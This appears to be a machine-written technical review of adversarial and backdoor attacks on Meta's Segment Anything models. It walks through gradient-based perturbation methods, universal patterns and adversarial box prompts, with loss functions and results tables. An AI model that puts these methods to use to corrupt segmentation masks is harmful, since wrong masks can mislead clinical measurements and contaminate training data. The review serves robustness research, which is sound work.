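# Adversarial and backdoor attacks on the Segment Anything Model, and the defences against them

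## How the Segment Anything Model works and how it can be attacked

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is an image segmentation model that Meta released in April 2023. Segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to which object. A user gives SAM an image and a prompt, such as a click on a dog, and SAM returns a mask, which is a grid with a one at every pixel of the dog and a zero everywhere else. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) presented SAM as a general tool, meant to work even on kinds of images that its training data did not cover. Meta put the model's weights online under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

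Anyone can download SAM, build on it and study how to break it. An attacker can add a faint pattern to an image so that SAM produces the wrong mask. An attacker can also tamper with the training of a model built on SAM, so that the model later produces a bad mask when a chosen trigger is present. Researchers have built both kinds of attack, and attacks on the successors SAM 2 (2024) and SAM 3 (2025) soon followed. They have done much less work on defences.

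### From image to mask

SAM first rescales an image and pads its shorter side to make a square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The image encoder then turns this square into features, which form a grid of 64 by 64 positions with 256 numbers at each. The encoder is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small patches and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention. Each grid position corresponds to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, but four of the encoder's layers apply attention across the whole grid, so a change in one corner of the image can alter the features in the opposite corner.

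A separate, much smaller prompt encoder turns the click into a vector of 256 numbers by adding a code for the click's position to a learned code for "foreground" or "background". A box becomes two such vectors, one for each of two opposite corners. If the user supplies a rough mask, a few convolutions shrink it to the size of the feature grid, and SAM adds the result directly to the image features.

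The mask decoder combines the image features with the prompt vectors. It has only two layers, in which the two sets of vectors attend to each other. The decoder then enlarges the feature grid fourfold and computes a score for each location. Locations with scores above zero form the mask. A user who clicks on a shirt may want the shirt or the whole person, so SAM produces three masks for a single click and estimates the quality of each. Software that needs one mask normally uses the one with the highest estimate.

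SAM doesn't identify the shape as a shirt, because the masks it was trained on carried no class names. The usual attack on an image classifier changes a label, say from "cat" to "toaster", but SAM's output has no label to change. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who describe *ATTACK-SAM* as the first full investigation of such attacks on SAM, instead made removing the mask their basic goal.

SAM's mask decoder needs less than 1% of the image encoder's compute. Once the encoder has produced an image's features, the prompt encoder and decoder together answer a prompt in about 50 milliseconds in a web browser. Mintun and colleagues designed SAM so that the slow encoder runs once per image and every later prompt reuses the stored features. To segment everything in a picture, they prompted SAM with a grid of 32 by 32 points, which makes 1,024 prompts on a single set of features. This reuse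 is also a weakness, because the decoder gets its information about the image only from those features, so damage to them affects every mask that anyone later requests. Several attacks target the encoder for this reason.

SAM's encoder comes in three sizes, which are ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H from smallest to largest. The default is ViT-H, which has 632 million parameters according to Brain Drip's course notes. In tests by Mintun and colleagues, ViT-H did much better than ViT-B but only slightly better than ViT-L. Attack papers differ in which size they use, and a result on ViT-B may not hold for ViT-H.

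The training set, SA-1B, has 11 million images and 1.1 billion masks, about 100 per image. A special version of SAM, trained on masks that people had helped to make, generated all of them automatically. Training took 68 hours on 256 A100 graphics processors, or roughly 17,400 processor-hours, and retraining SAM from scratch to resist attacks would take at least as much computation. Random noise added to the corners of the training boxes prepared SAM for imprecise prompts, but the default run used no data augmentation on the images and included none that had been deliberately perturbed.

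### What SAM 2 and SAM 3 add

*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to video by adding a memory, while keeping SAM's prompt encoder and most of the decoder's design. After each frame, a memory encoder combines the predicted mask with the frame's features and stores the result in a memory bank, which holds a limited number of recent frames and the frames on which the user gave a prompt. Before the decoder works on a new frame, an attention step mixes these memories into the frame's features. This lets the user click on an object once, in the first frame, and get its mask in all the later ones. SAM 2 also estimates whether the object is in the current frame, since objects can leave the picture or pass behind other things. Its image encoder is Hiera, a newer one that the survey *On Efficient Variants of Segment Anything Model* (2024) describes as more efficient than ViT-H.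 On a still image the memory is empty and SAM 2 behaves like SAM, but on video an attacker can also corrupt the memory.

SAM 3 accepts concepts as prompts. The user types a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", or draws a box around one example, and SAM 3 returns a mask for every matching object, where a click in SAM or SAM 2 yields one object. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, built it from a detector, which finds the matching objects, and a tracker in the style of SAM 2, with one image encoder feeding both. The detector proposes candidate objects and scores each of them. A separate component, the presence token, yields a single probability for the whole image: that the concept occurs in it at all. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, write the final score of candidate $i$ as

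$$s_i = \sigma(\ell_i)\cdot\sigma(p)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the candidate's raw score, $p$ is the raw presence score, and $\sigma$ squeezes each into the range from 0 to 1. With the cut-off of 0.5 that they use, a candidate whose own probability is 0.9 survives a presence probability of 0.8, because the product is 0.72. At a presence probability of 0.5 the product is 0.45 and the mask disappears, however well it fitted the object. The same factor multiplies every candidate, so one low number can empty the whole output.

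### Where a wrong mask matters

A bad mask is a nuisance in photo editing, where the user can click again, but it is more serious in other uses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists medical image analysis and infrastructure detection among the tasks to which researchers applied SAM within months of its release. Medical work has continued with SAM 2, and *Unleashing the Potential of SAM2 for Biomedical Images and Videos* (2024) surveys only that work. If a clinician measures a lesion from a mask that is too small, the measurement will also be too small, and nothing else in SAM's output would reveal the error.

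Annotation is another such use, though less obvious. Meta used SAM to make training data for its successors. In the first phase of work on SAM 2, annotators outlined objects frame by frame with SAM and edited the results by hand, and Ravi and colleagues made their validation and test sets in the same way. For SAM 3, people corrected faulty masks in a browser tool that runs the original SAM. An annotator would notice an empty mask at once, but a boundary that has shifted by a few pixels is easier to miss. The error would then pass into the next model's training data, or into the test set that researchers use to judge it.

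### How an attack finds its pattern

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gives a wrong output. Write $x$ for the clean image with pixel values between 0 and 1, $p$ for the prompt, $f$ for SAM and $M$ for the mask that SAM returns on the clean image. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$, an image-sized array of small numbers, that solves

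$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta,\,p),\,M\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $L$ is a loss that grows as the new mask departs from $M$. The constraint prevents any pixel value from changing by more than $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. A common choice is 8/255. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget allows a value of 120 to become anything from 112 to 128. People rarely notice such a change when it is spread over a photograph.

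Training a network means adjusting its weights along the gradient of a loss. An attack uses the same machinery with the roles swapped: the weights stay fixed and the attacker adjusts the image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

The sign of each entry in the gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether a small increase or decrease in that pixel value raises the loss. FGSM uses only the sign and moves every value by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixel values, this would be the best possible change, because the budget limits each value separately. The loss would then rise by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A 1,024 by 1,024 input with three colour channels has more than three million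 values, so tiny contributions add up to a large effect, which is most of the reason such a faint pattern can change the output so much.

The loss is not a straight line, though, and the gradient at the clean image soon stops being a good guide. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh after each:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x_k + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_k,\,p),\,M)\big)\Big)$$

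The step size is $\alpha$. The operation $\Pi$ clips the result so that every value stays within $\varepsilon$ of the original and between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues ran ten steps of 2/255 with a budget $\varepsilon$ of 8/255. Four steps in one direction use up the budget, which leaves six to change a pixel's direction if the first was a poor choice. PGD was clearly the stronger of the two methods in their tests, and it has become the standard attack.

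The attacker must also choose a loss. To make a mask vanish, Zhang and colleagues penalised every score in proportion to the square of its distance above −10, a value typical of background pixels, and ignored scores already below that. They stepped against the gradient to reduce this loss. Ignoring the low scores matters because a plain squared error would direct part of the attack towards raising them to −10. Attackers use other losses for other goals, such as making SAM draw a mask they have chosen.

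### What the attacker knows and controls

The equations above assume that the attacker has the model's weights, the prompt and the particular image. Attack papers relax these assumptions in different combinations, and their results can be interpreted only in light of the assumptions each paper makes.

An attacker needs a model's weights to compute its gradients, and one who can read them has white-box access. Assuming such access is pessimistic for many commercial models but realistic for SAM, SAM 2 and SAM 3, because Meta has published their weights. *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines its attacker as someone with the open SAM 2 model and public datasets, which are available to almost anyone with a graphics card. If a downstream model is private, such as one that a hospital has fine-tuned from SAM, the attacker has only black-box access to it. The attacker can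 still compute a perturbation on the public SAM in the hope that it also works on the private model. This is called a transfer attack.

An attacker who posts an altered image online cannot know where a user will click, and a perturbation computed for one click may have little effect on the mask for another. A prompt-agnostic attack has to work whatever the prompt is. The attacker can average the gradient over many guessed prompts, or can attack the image features, which SAM computes before it processes any prompt.

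An attacker also chooses between one image and all of them. The loop above makes a pattern for a single photograph and has to start again for the next. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern for every image, and in the version of Zhou and colleagues for every prompt as well. They minimise the average overlap between SAM 2's masks and the true ones:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,p}\big[\operatorname{IoU}\big(f(x+\delta,\,p),\,y\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

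Here $y$ is the true mask, the subscript on the norm names the measure of size, and IoU measures overlap. The attacker runs the optimisation once and afterwards only has to add the pattern, which suits a live video feed where there is no time to run PGD on each frame. The optimisation is harder, though, because one pattern must work on every input. Zhou and colleagues allowed their universal pattern a perturbation of up to 10/255 and the per-image variant up to 8/255, so even within a single paper the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

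Finally, an attacker may act while the model is in use or during training. The attacks described so far all change only the input, not the model's weights. An attacker who can add images to a fine-tuning set can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the image later activates. For a backdoor, the pixel budget matters less than whether the model still appears to work normally on ordinary images.

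Researchers often assume, without discussing it, that an attacker can alter an image after it has been resized for the model. Zhou and colleagues resize every frame to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, Wang and colleagues resize every image to 1,008 by 1,008, and their universal patterns have the same dimensions. An attacker who can change only the original file would need a pattern that still works after resizing, and probably after image compression too. Success in these experiments is therefore good evidence that the model is fragile, but weaker evidence of what an outsider could do to a deployed system.

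### How papers measure the damage

The usual measure of similarity between two masks is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels they share divided by the number that at least one of them covers. Suppose the clean mask has 100 pixels, the attacked mask has 40, and 30 pixels lie in both. The union is 100 + 40 − 30 = 110, and the IoU is 30/110, or about 0.27. Identical masks score 1, and an empty mask scores 0 against any object. IoU does not show whether an attack shrank or enlarged the mask. An attacked mask of 370 pixels that contained the entire clean mask would also score about 0.27.

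The mean of this value over many masks is the mIoU, which some papers give as a fraction and others as a percentage. More importantly, papers differ in what they compare the attacked mask with. Zhang and colleagues use SAM's own mask on the clean image, so the score without an attack is 1 by construction. Zhou and colleagues use the true mask from the dataset, so SAM scores below 1 even without an attack. On photographs of people, Mintun and colleagues measured an mIoU between 51.5% and 62.9% from one click, depending on the group of people, and above 90% from three clicks. The one-click scores are low largely because a single click is ambiguous, and SAM may segment the shirt when the dataset's mask covers the whole person. An mIoU of 50% after an attack therefore means severe damage with three clicks but almost none with one. Ambiguity also affects comparisons with the clean mask, because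 a perturbation that switches SAM from the shirt to the whole person lowers the IoU sharply even though both masks are valid.

Papers on SAM 3 need other measures because a phrase may match several objects or none. Wang and colleagues report average precision, which also penalises missed objects and false detections, and cgF1, the score Meta introduced with SAM 3.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the attack reaches its goal, which each paper defines for itself. The earlier mask with an IoU of 0.27 counts as a success if the goal is an IoU below 0.5, but as a failure if the goal is an empty mask. A test set made up entirely of such cases would have an ASR of 100% under the first definition and 0% under the second. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the new mask is empty or has "a much smaller area" than the clean one. They give no threshold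 for "much smaller", so an attack that shrinks a mask from 100 pixels to 40 could count as either a success or a failure.

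## Attacks on a single image, from one known prompt to any prompt

SAM is easiest to attack when the attacker knows its weights, the image and the exact point the user will click. Zhang and colleagues started with this case in May 2023, and in later papers the attacker doesn't know where the user will click.

### Removing the mask for a known point

ClipMSE, the loss that Zhang and colleagues minimised to empty a mask, penalises only the scores above −10:

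$$L(\delta)=\sum_{i,j}\Big(\max\big(y_{ij},\,-10\big)+10\Big)^2$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of the perturbed image. A pixel with a score of 12 adds 22² = 484 to the loss, a pixel with a score of 2 adds 144, and a pixel at −10 or below adds nothing. The loss therefore gives the most weight to the pixels that are most firmly inside the mask.

At a budget of 8/255, one FGSM step reduced the mean overlap with the clean mask from 1 to 0.48, and ten PGD steps reduced it to 0.049. When Zhang and colleagues used a squared error without the clipping, FGSM did about as well, reducing the overlap to 0.49, but PGD reduced it only to 0.16. The clipping matters more with PGD because a single step seldom pushes a pixel's score below −10, while over ten steps more and more pixels fall below it.

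These figures assume that the user clicks exactly where the attacker expected. When Zhang and colleagues computed a perturbation for one point and tested it on another, the mIoU was 0.42, so many masks survived at least in part. They suspected that the perturbation acts mainly near the chosen point, because SAM draws its mask around that point. To spread the effect, they attacked many points at once. The mIoU for an unseen point fell to 0.12 with 100 points and to 0.097 with 400, which is still about twice the mIoU of an attack on a known click. Only the small decoder has to run again for each extra point, and each run uses less than 1% of the encoder's compute, so attacking 400 points takes at most about five times as much compute as attacking one.

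Zhang and colleagues also computed a perturbation on an image classifier instead of SAM, then gave SAM the perturbed image. In their example, several masks disappeared but many remained.

### Making SAM draw a chosen mask

The same method can enlarge a mask. Zhang and colleagues replaced the −10 with a positive value and clipped the scores from above instead of below. In their example, SAM then returned the entire image as one object.

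To produce a mask of a chosen shape, the attacker needs high scores inside the shape and low scores everywhere else. Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, set the target scores at 40 inside and −10 outside, and penalise the squared difference from them. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of attack to move a mask, flip it, and replace it with a circle or a square. They also used masks from other photographs as targets, and in one case a click on a dog returned a cow-shaped mask.

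The evidence for these chosen masks is a set of selected pictures, with no success rate, and some of the pictures show partial failures. When the target was a pair of human legs elsewhere in the photograph, part of the dog stayed in the mask, and other results had small stray patches. Copying a mask to a new position was easier than moving it, because moving also requires the attack to erase the original.

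### Two wider robustness studies

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023) measured much less damage in *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*. They tested ViT-H on 11,186 images from SA-1B, prompting it with one random point inside a random annotated mask. Their strongest attack reduced the mIoU from 0.954 to about 0.60, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reached 0.049.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the two groups measured. Huang and colleagues scored whichever of SAM's three masks fitted the true mask best. Their mIoU also appears to average the overlap for the object with the overlap for the background. If an attack empties the mask of a small object, the object scores 0 but the background scores nearly 1, so the mean is about 0.5. On that scale, 0.60 is close to complete removal, and Huang and colleagues found that most of the drop was in the object's score. Their attack was also somewhat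 weaker. It used steps of 1/255, so it needed eight of its ten steps to reach the edge of an 8/255 budget. It also maximised SAM's training loss, which rises with any kind of error, not only an empty mask.

The ranking of the attacks agrees with the earlier work. At 8/255, FGSM lowered the mean pixel accuracy from 0.976 to 0.897, while PGD and the closely related BIM lowered it to about 0.68. SegPGD, a version of PGD designed for segmentation models, had no advantage here, lowering it to 0.693.

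Huang and colleagues repeated the test on 200 street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset, where SAM's mIoU before the attacks was lower, at 0.782. They report the largest fall as 0.225, but they also report an mIoU of 0.667 under BIM, one of the two strongest attacks, which would be a fall of only 0.115. The KITTI results are therefore good evidence that the attacks work on street scenes, but they don't reliably show how much the attacks lower mIoU.

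The same study tested 15 kinds of ordinary damage, such as noise, blur and fog. Even at the highest of five severity levels, most lowered the mIoU on SA-1B by less than 12%; zoom blur lowered it the most. SAM tolerates obvious damage to an image fairly well, but fails on far fainter changes when an attacker uses the gradient to choose them. Qiao and colleagues found similar results in another 2023 study, which also covered changes of style, occlusion and local patches. Zheng and colleagues summarise that study as showing that SAM was robust to everything tested except adversarial examples.

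### Any point inside a region

Someone who wants to hide one object doesn't need to defeat every possible click, only the clicks that fall on the object. Shen, Li and Wang (2024), in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, let the attacker draw a rectangle around the object and look for a perturbation that works for any point inside it:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim R}\big[L(x+\delta,\,p)\big]$$

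The point $p$ is drawn at random from the rectangle $R$, and $L$ is the ClipMSE loss. To compute this average exactly, the attacker would have to run the decoder for every pixel in the rectangle. The Sampling-based Region Attack (S-RA) instead averages the loss over an evenly spaced grid of points. The test uses new random points, so the attack succeeds only if it also works between the grid points.

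S-RA works well on the model that it was computed on but transfers poorly to a larger one. The Transferable Region Attack (T-RA) deals with this by varying the image during the attack. At each step it makes several altered copies of the image:

$$\mathrm{ST}(x)=\mathrm{iDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x+\eta)\odot M\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise, and DCT is the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. The attack multiplies the strength of each wave pattern by its own random factor between $1-\rho$ and $1+\rho$, listed in $M$, and turns the result back into an image. It then adds the current perturbation to every copy, computes a PGD step for each and averages the steps. Shen and colleagues reason that different versions of SAM depend on different frequencies, and that a perturbation that works on all the copies is therefore less specific to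 one model.

They tested 200 images from SA-1B, with rectangles one third of the image's width and height. The baseline was Zhang and colleagues' attack, run only on the centre of the rectangle. All perturbations came from ViT-B. The table gives the mIoU with the clean mask in per cent, so lower values mean more damage.

| Budget ε | Centre point, on ViT-B | S-RA, on ViT-B | Centre point, on ViT-H | S-RA, on ViT-H | T-RA (ρ = 0.1), on ViT-H |
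|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 20.56 | 2.99 | 59.58 | 46.32 | 45.01 |
| 4/255 | 10.48 | 1.75 | 48.49 | 43.32 | 17.70 |
| 8/255 | 4.28 | 1.52 | 43.95 | 40.75 | 9.34 |
| 16/255 | 3.69 | 1.27 | 32.47 | 31.64 | 11.43 |

On ViT-B at 8/255, even attacking the centre point alone reduced the overlap for other points in the rectangle to 4.28%. Zhang and colleagues had measured 42% for a pattern computed on one point and tested on another, but their second point could be anywhere in the image, whereas two points inside a small rectangle often lie on the same object. The grid makes a large difference only at small budgets.

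On ViT-H, T-RA is clearly the best of the three attacks from 4/255 upwards, but it is less certain that rescaling frequencies is the reason. Shen and colleagues varied ρ at a budget of 4/255. With ρ = 0.01, which lets each wave pattern change by at most 1%, the mIoU on ViT-H was still 19.32%, compared with 17.70% for the best setting and 43.32% for S-RA. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something other than the rescaling, most likely the random noise and the averaging over several copies. A finer grid also strengthened the attack, lowering the mIoU at 8/255 from 12.69% with points 80 pixels apart to 8.97% with points 50 pixels apart.

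Shen and colleagues also uploaded a few images to Meta's public SAM demo, with perturbations made using ViT-B at 8/255. Some of the attacks worked, but not for every point in the rectangle, and they were less effective than on the local models. The test has no success rate because the researchers picked the images by hand and the web interface was too limited for them to count successes. According to Huang and colleagues, the demo uses ViT-H by default. T-RA did well on a local copy of ViT-H, so the change of model alone probably doesn't explain the weaker results. Shen and colleagues suggest that the service may process uploaded images or apply countermeasures. Ordinary resizing or compression might be enough to explain the difference.

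Several other papers study perturbations that carry over from one prompt to another. Huang, Fan and colleagues presented such attacks in *Segment Shards* (April 2024). *Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything Model* (October 2024) studied whether an image attacked with one or more prompts also yields wrong masks for unseen ones. Long, Xu and colleagues also aimed for transfer between types of prompt in *Robust SAM* (2025).

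### Attacking the features instead of the mask

All of these attacks run SAM from start to finish and measure what happens to the masks, so they need prompts to work with. Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, dropped the prompt from the attack and simply moved the image features, on which every mask depends, as far as possible from their clean values:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

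The function $\phi$ is the image encoder. For SAM, its output is about a million numbers, and the objective is the sum of their squared changes. The objective doesn't include the prompt, the decoder or the masks, so increasing it doesn't guarantee worse masks. Croce and Hein assumed that the decoder could not produce good masks from badly distorted features, whatever the prompt, and they tested this assumption.

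At $\delta=0$, the distance in the objective is at its minimum of zero, and its gradient is also zero. A search that began at the clean image would never leave it, so the attack has to start from a small random perturbation. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

They attacked ViT-H on 100 images from ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with precise object outlines. Each image had a single perturbation for all its objects. The prompt for each of the 589 objects was one point, the pixel furthest from the object's border. They compared SAM's highest-rated mask for each object with the true one.

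| Budget ε | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU with the true mask (%) | 59.86 | 16.71 | 11.63 | 9.42 | 7.33 |

The clean score is only about 60% because a single click is ambiguous. The smallest budget, 1/255, already causes about four fifths of the total damage. At that budget, a pixel value of 120 can only become 119, 120 or 121. No one would see the difference, so an attacker who needs the pattern to be invisible loses little of the attack's effect. These values can't be compared directly with those of Zhang and colleagues, who used ten steps instead of 100 and measured against SAM's own clean mask.

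A user who gets a bad mask will usually click again, but in Croce and Hein's tests extra points generally didn't bring the object back, least of all at 8/255. They tried up to four points on the object combined with four outside it, using the same perturbed image throughout. For boxes, they tested budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The masks were often nearly empty or covered the part of the box outside the object, and some extended beyond the box. Masks of small and medium-sized objects were affected most. Part of the correct mask reliably survived only when the box enclosed the whole image, in which case the correct mask was the background. In SAM's automatic mode, which segments everything from a grid of points, a budget of 1/255 markedly changed most results. Some large areas of even colour remained at that budget but disappeared at 2/255 or 4/255. The results for multiple points, boxes and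 automatic segmentation are example pictures, so only the single-point results show how often the attack works.

SAM's automatic mode has an optional setting that offers some protection, but it is a weak defence against an attacker who expects it. The setting cuts the image into overlapping crops, segments each crop separately and merges the results. With it, SAM still found several objects, especially small ones, in some attacked images. Croce and Hein suggest that every pixel of the perturbation contributes to the distortion, so a piece of it is less effective. They then designed an attack for this setting. In 80% of its steps, the attack uses a random crop, with sides between 30% and 90% of the image's, and updates only that part of the perturbation. It did more damage than the original attack when SAM used crops, and only slightly less when SAM did not.

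Croce and Hein also attacked SEEM, a model that accepts object names as prompts. A perturbation of 1/255, computed on SEEM's image encoder without any text, noticeably damaged the masks for all the names they tried. The weakness therefore lies in the shared design, in which one encoder serves every prompt, rather than in the use of points and boxes. They then used the same objective to create a single pattern that works on all images.

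### Copying the features of another image

Pushing the features away from their clean values produces bad masks but gives the attacker no control over them. Zheng and colleagues wanted SAM to respond to a click on the attacked image with the mask it would produce for the same click on a target image. They measure overlap with the target's mask, so a higher mIoU means a more successful attack, unlike in the earlier results.

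They first tried the direct approach, which kept the earlier targets of 40 and −10 and summed the loss over many random points. They used ViT-B, 100 images from SA-1B and a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested each perturbation on 64 new points. With 100 training points, the mIoU was 57.57% on the training points and 47.03% on the new points.

Training on more points would not have solved the problem. The 10-percentage-point gap arises because the perturbation overfits the training points, and the gap would shrink towards zero as their number grew. But the score on the training points was falling as Zheng and colleagues added more, because the same limited perturbation had to work for all of them. If the two scores eventually meet, they should therefore meet below 57.57%.

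Their alternative, the prompt-agnostic targeted attack (PATA), leaves out the decoder and copies the target's features:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x_{\text{target}})\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

If the features matched perfectly, the decoder would receive the same input as for the target image and would return the target's mask for every prompt. Prompts cannot conflict, since the same features work for all of them. In practice the budget allows only an approximate match, but PATA reached 75.71%, far above the direct attack. Measuring distance with two other losses made little difference, giving 74.52% and 75.48%.

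Against a model that it was not computed on, PATA did much worse. Perturbations from ViT-B gave 26.36% on ViT-L and 22.78% on ViT-H. Zheng and colleagues looked for the reason in what they call feature dominance. They add the attacked image to an unrelated one, pass the sum through the encoder and ask which of the two images its features resemble more:

$$fd=\cos(f_{\text{adv}},\,f_{\text{mix}})-\cos(f_{\text{com}},\,f_{\text{mix}})$$

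The three sets of features belong to the attacked image, the competing image and their sum, and cos measures how closely two sets point in the same direction. For an ordinary photograph, the value should be near zero on average because neither image has an advantage. As PATA ran for more steps, the attacked image came closer to the target, but the value fell, meaning that another image could more easily drown out its features. Zheng and colleagues concluded that such features are too fragile to transfer well.

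PATA+ and PATA++ add a term to the loss that rewards dominance. PATA+ uses several other photographs at every step, so it needs a supply of them and much more computation. PATA++ uses only one competing image per step, a random patch from the attacked photograph, so it needs no outside images. It raised the mIoU to 30.92% on ViT-L and 26.58% on ViT-H. Smoothing the gradients, an older technique for improving transfer, raised it further to 33.53% and 30.16%.

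The gains are consistent but modest, and even the best result is less than half of what PATA achieves on its own model. Some of the overlap may be chance, since unrelated masks can share pixels. When Zheng and colleagues gave the new term ten times its usual weight, the attack largely failed, but the mIoU was still around 14%. Their explanation still has some independent support, because momentum, another common technique for improving transfer, lowered feature dominance in their tests and made the attack transfer worse.

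A target may be a poor choice if a small perturbation can't bring the image's features close to it. *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation* (2024) reports that attacks which move the features towards a target transfer better than attacks which only push them away. Its method uses a deformed copy of the original image as the target, rather than a second photograph. It adjusts the deformation to change the structure of the scene while keeping the features within reach of a small perturbation. The attack worked on promptable models with several architectures. Attacks on fine-tuned models depend on this kind of transfer.

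### Errors in the prompt itself

SAM can also fail on an unmodified image when the prompt is slightly off. In *BREPS*, Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) studied this for box prompts. Tests of segmentation models usually use the tight box, the smallest rectangle around the true mask, sometimes with a little random jitter, but people don't draw such boxes. Moskalenko and colleagues asked 2,500 people to draw boxes around objects in 500 images from ten datasets, three of them medical. Each participant saw the image for three seconds and the target object alone for another three, then drew a box on the full image. Half the participants used phones, and their boxes were less accurate than those drawn on desktop computers.

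Mask quality varied widely across the 25,000 boxes. For ViT-H on COCO objects, the IoU for the same object had a standard deviation of about 13 points between users. Sloppy drawing explained little of this variation, since how closely a box matched the tight box correlated only weakly with mask quality on nine of the ten datasets.

On a few images, the researchers tried boxes of every width and height centred on the object, which took about a million runs of the model per image. They kept the boxes centred because searching over all four coordinates would have taken about a trillion runs. Most reasonable boxes gave good masks, but some similar boxes gave much worse ones, and moving one side of a box by a single pixel could ruin the mask.

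BREPS finds these holes with gradients. SAM's output depends smoothly on the coordinates of the box, so an attacker can keep the image and the weights fixed and adjust the box instead of the pixels. Without a further constraint the search would simply move the box off the object. Moskalenko and colleagues therefore added a term for realism:

$$\min_{B}\;\operatorname{Dice}\big(f(x,B),\,y\big)-\lambda\,\log g\big(d(B,\,B^*)\big)$$

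Like IoU, Dice measures overlap, in this case between the mask for box $B$ and the true mask $y$. The distance $d$ between $B$ and the tight box $B^*$ grows when the boxes overlap less, when their centres move apart and when their proportions differ. The function $g$ is a probability curve fitted to the distances in the user study. It peaks at a distance of about 0.1 and drops to zero for a perfect box, so the search favours boxes that are off by about as much as people's usually are. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1. The search starts from the tight box and runs for 50 steps, taking less than two seconds per object for ViT-B on an A100 graphics processor. The same search finds the best plausible box if the sign of the Dice term is reversed.

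The table shows the IoU in per cent for the tight box and the worst box found. ADE20K is the set of everyday scenes that Croce and Hein used, BUID contains breast ultrasound images, and SAM 2.1 is an updated release of SAM 2.

| Model | COCO | ADE20K | BUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, ViT-B | 86.95 → 67.73 | 79.93 → 42.31 | 77.55 → 55.87 |
| SAM, ViT-H | 87.48 → 74.72 | 77.97 → 49.24 | 75.28 → 58.86 |
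| SAM 2.1, largest encoder | 87.80 → 59.77 | 75.87 → 23.39 | 80.22 → 49.04 |

Moskalenko and colleagues report an average drop of about 30% IoU across all the models and datasets they tested. SAM with ViT-H drops less, by about 17 points on average over the ten datasets. SAM 2.1 has similar or better scores with tight boxes but drops much further, so a comparison that used only tight boxes would miss its main weakness. The best plausible boxes scored only about 3 points higher than the tight ones.

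In the user study, hand-drawn boxes lowered ViT-H's score on COCO objects by 3 or 4 points on average, from 88.62% with tight boxes to 85.70% with boxes drawn on desktop computers and 84.59% with boxes drawn on phones. The worst box that BREPS found for the same model on COCO lowered the score by almost 13 points, so it doesn't predict what users will experience. Some of the worst boxes may be ones that nobody would draw, because the realism term depends only on the distance from the tight box. It treats all boxes at the same distance as equally likely, even if people tend to err in some directions more than others.

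## Universal perturbations that work on any image

A universal perturbation has to work on every image, so the attacker computes it in advance from a small collection of images. For $n$ images with $k$ prompts each, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}L\big(f(x_i+\delta,\,p_{ij}),\,f(x_i,\,p_{ij})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

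The same $\delta$ appears in every term of the average. To be universal, the pattern must also work on images and prompts that the attacker did not use to compute it.

Croce and Hein extended their attack on SAM's image features to create a universal perturbation. Because the features don't depend on the prompt, Croce and Hein only had to sum over images. They used 100 photographs, drew ten at random for each step and ran 500 steps, which takes 5,000 gradient computations. Their attack on a single image took 100 steps, so creating the universal pattern takes about as much computation as attacking 50 photographs one by one. Attacking a new photograph then only requires adding the pattern to it. They also stretched or shrank the pattern to fit each photograph, so the attack doesn't require access to the image after SAM has resized it.

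To measure the damage, they made patterns with a shorter run of 100 steps and tested them on the same 589 ADE20K objects. The table shows the mIoU with the true masks in per cent. Without an attack it was 59.86%.

| Budget ε | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new pattern for each image | 16.71 | 11.63 | 9.42 | 7.33 |
| One universal pattern | 58.98 | 45.09 | 20.08 | 11.24 |

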